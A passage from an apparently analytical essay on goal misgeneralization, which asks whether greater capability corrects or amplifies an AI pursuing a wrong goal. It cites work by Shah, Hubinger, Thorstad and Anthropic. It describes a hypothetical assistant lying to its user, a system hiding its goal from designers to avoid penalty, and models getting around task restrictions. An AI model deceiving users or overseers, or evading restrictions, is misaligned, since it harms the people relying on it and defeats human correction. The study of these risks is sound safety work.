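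Marklund and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Under their assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over. A coding agent that maintained software for an electricity grid would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted, let alone to cause serious harm. But the second example depends on someone reviewing the agent's changes. An agent that could operate the grid directly might cause a blackout without any skill.

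The harm a mistake can do depends largely on what people let the system control, and engineers can limit it with precautions such as independent checks and gradual deployment. These precautions also help against wrong goals, but a capable system pursuing a wrong goal might look for ways around them, while a system that merely makes mistakes has no reason to. In Shah and colleagues' game with coloured spheres, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed a misleading partner scored well below zero.

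For current systems, accidents may well be a larger problem than wrong goals. Greater capability should make many accidents rarer, but it makes a wrong goal more dangerous. A planning error is also less reassuring than the word "accident" suggests, because a stale value estimate produces the same mistake every time. If many copies of a system shared that estimate, they would all make the same mistake.

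### Understanding a goal and adopting it

Progress in AI might solve the problem, because a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what its designers meant. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies this argument to a game that rewards opening chests with keys. A simple game-playing agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but he thinks a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to do so. He expects misgeneralization to become narrower and rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. When he asked GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests, it replied that this would be a poor strategy because the game rewarded only opened chests.

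If the behaviour is a planning error, understanding that the remaining keys open nothing would be enough to correct it. That information is useful to an agent whose goal is to open chests, but not to one whose goal is to collect keys, because it never needed the keys to open anything. Anyone who assumes that understanding will correct the behaviour is therefore assuming that the agent already has the right goal.

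The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants. When the pandemic begins, the assistant knows that Alice would rather meet by video call, but it still tries to book a table. It uses its knowledge of what she wants to persuade her more effectively, telling her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

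Understanding could also make a wrong goal harder to find. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) compare two advanced systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but is smart enough to know that the designers would penalize it for acting on that goal, so the two behave identically in training. A system that merely planned badly would have no reason to hide anything. But Shah and colleagues also see an opportunity, because a system that deceives people about its goal must in some sense "know" that they would object, and researchers might be able to detect that knowledge inside it.

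The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it leaves open which ones training tends to produce. Thorstad's argument is stronger if we take it as a claim about training. Language models receive most of their tasks as instructions, and developers train them to work out what a user wants and do it. A model that understood instructions better would then also have better goals. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, identify another way capability could help. A small network may be unable to represent the intended goal accurately, and a larger one is less likely to have this limitation. But they also think a larger network is more likely to develop an internal planner with its own goal.

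They give a simple example of how training can fail to connect the two. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards an agent when the lamp is lit. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit will behave identically, so selecting agents by their behaviour can't separate them. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour substitute goals, because a system with such goals doesn't have to trace each step back to its purpose.

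Language models' behavior supports Thorstad's argument less than their statements do. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. The prompt told it to answer once it knew every value. When the problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" Newer models have made similar mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched useless keys, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that an intermediate goal had expired but did not fully act on the new one.

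None of these models did anything dangerous, and in many tests current models do act on what they understand. Training probably can tie a system's goals to its understanding, but mainly through situations where pursuing a subgoal doesn't serve its purpose. Language models encounter far more of these situations than an agent trained only in mazes where keys were scarce, so Thorstad is right that they are less likely to repeat its mistake. But they might still make a similar mistake with a subgoal that was always useful in their own training.

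### Systems that behave well because they are limited

Hubinger and colleagues describe a case, which they call suboptimality alignment, in which better reasoning makes a well-behaved system behave worse. The system has a wrong goal, but some defect in its reasoning leads it to do what its designers want. On the planning-error reading, by contrast, the system has the right goal and behaves badly because of its defects.

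Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well and scores highly in training. If its world model later improves enough to correct this mistake, it will stop cleaning, because cleaning doesn't serve its goal. The defect could also be a failure to find other plans. A system might know only one simple way to reach its goal, which happens to suit its designers, until it has run long enough to find another.

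Similarly, the corridor agent with an internal reward of 0.2 per key went straight to the chest at depths 4 and 5 only because its search was too short to include a key as well. Developers testing it at those depths would have had no warning of the detours that began at depth 6.

Shah and colleagues observed something similar in an agent that learned continually while chopping down trees for reward. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to spare them when they were scarce. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the game and got almost no reward for a long time. With more training, it learned to leave enough trees standing. But in a version where the trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it chopped down every one. Further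 training can correct a habit like this only if the agent can still learn from what remains after the first failure.

That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better planning, because the agent's skill and preferences changed together. But it does show that good results from a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one. Anthropic faced this problem when assessing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that if earlier models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, heavy use would have revealed warning signs. Anthropic takes the absence of such signs as some evidence about the new model, but gives it less weight than before because capabilities increased more than in previous releases.

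### What laboratories and researchers expect

Statements from 2025 and 2026 give little support to the idea that wrong goals will be corrected simply because AI systems become more capable. The first of Barak's personal opinions in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), advances in relevant capabilities could let systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively.

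Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model still sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles in its tasks, and its greater skill in programming and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably because he can take them on harder climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but each lapse does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half.

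More capable models aren't reliably better aligned either. In Anthropic's tests, the later Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, though better than most earlier Claude models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models from two families on 80 test cases each. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was unsafe in 10 cases where the smaller one was safe, and safe in 4 where the smaller one was unsafe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the numbers were 1 and 13. These tests measure many kinds of misconduct, so a model could do badly on them without having turned a means into an end.

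Anthropic discusses a similar category to the keys problem, which it calls proxy misalignment, where each training example looks harmless but the examples together teach the model something unintended. The company expects such faults to be less severe than some others at current capability levels, because it sees no reason for them to be consistent across contexts or for the model to hide them. One form that concerns it is a model that learns to seek power because power helps with many tasks. It therefore looked for training environments where gaining power or resources would help a model score well, and found none that raised concern. If the terminal-goal reading is right, this is the kind of precaution to take, because it tries to keep a means from becoming a goal instead of relying on a later model to correct the mistake.

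### What a toy maze can support

The keys-and-chests game and the corridor calculations show what can go wrong and why the cause matters, but not how often a means becomes an end in larger systems. Shah and colleagues caution that many examples of goal misgeneralization come from setups that researchers designed to produce it, so these examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

The maze also can't show how much harm a wrong goal would do. At worst, a chest stays shut. The agent eventually runs out of keys, has no overseer to deceive, and can't gain any power beyond the maze. Thorstad argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe. He notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but the arguments for catastrophe need a system that cares far too little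 about what happens to humanity. An agent that wants keys and chests in moderate proportions is closer to the green tea system.

Whether to improve planning depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that better planning would gain G if the planning-error reading is true and lose L if the terminal-goal reading is true. It is then worth trying only if the probability of a wrong goal is below G/(G + L). In the corridor, deepening the search from 7 steps to 10 gains 0.307 for the planner with the stale estimate and loses 0.081 for the agent that values keys at 0.5 each, so better planning is worth trying unless a wrong goal is more than about 79 per cent likely. If the loss were a hundred times the gain, better planning would be worth trying only if that probability were below about 1 per cent.
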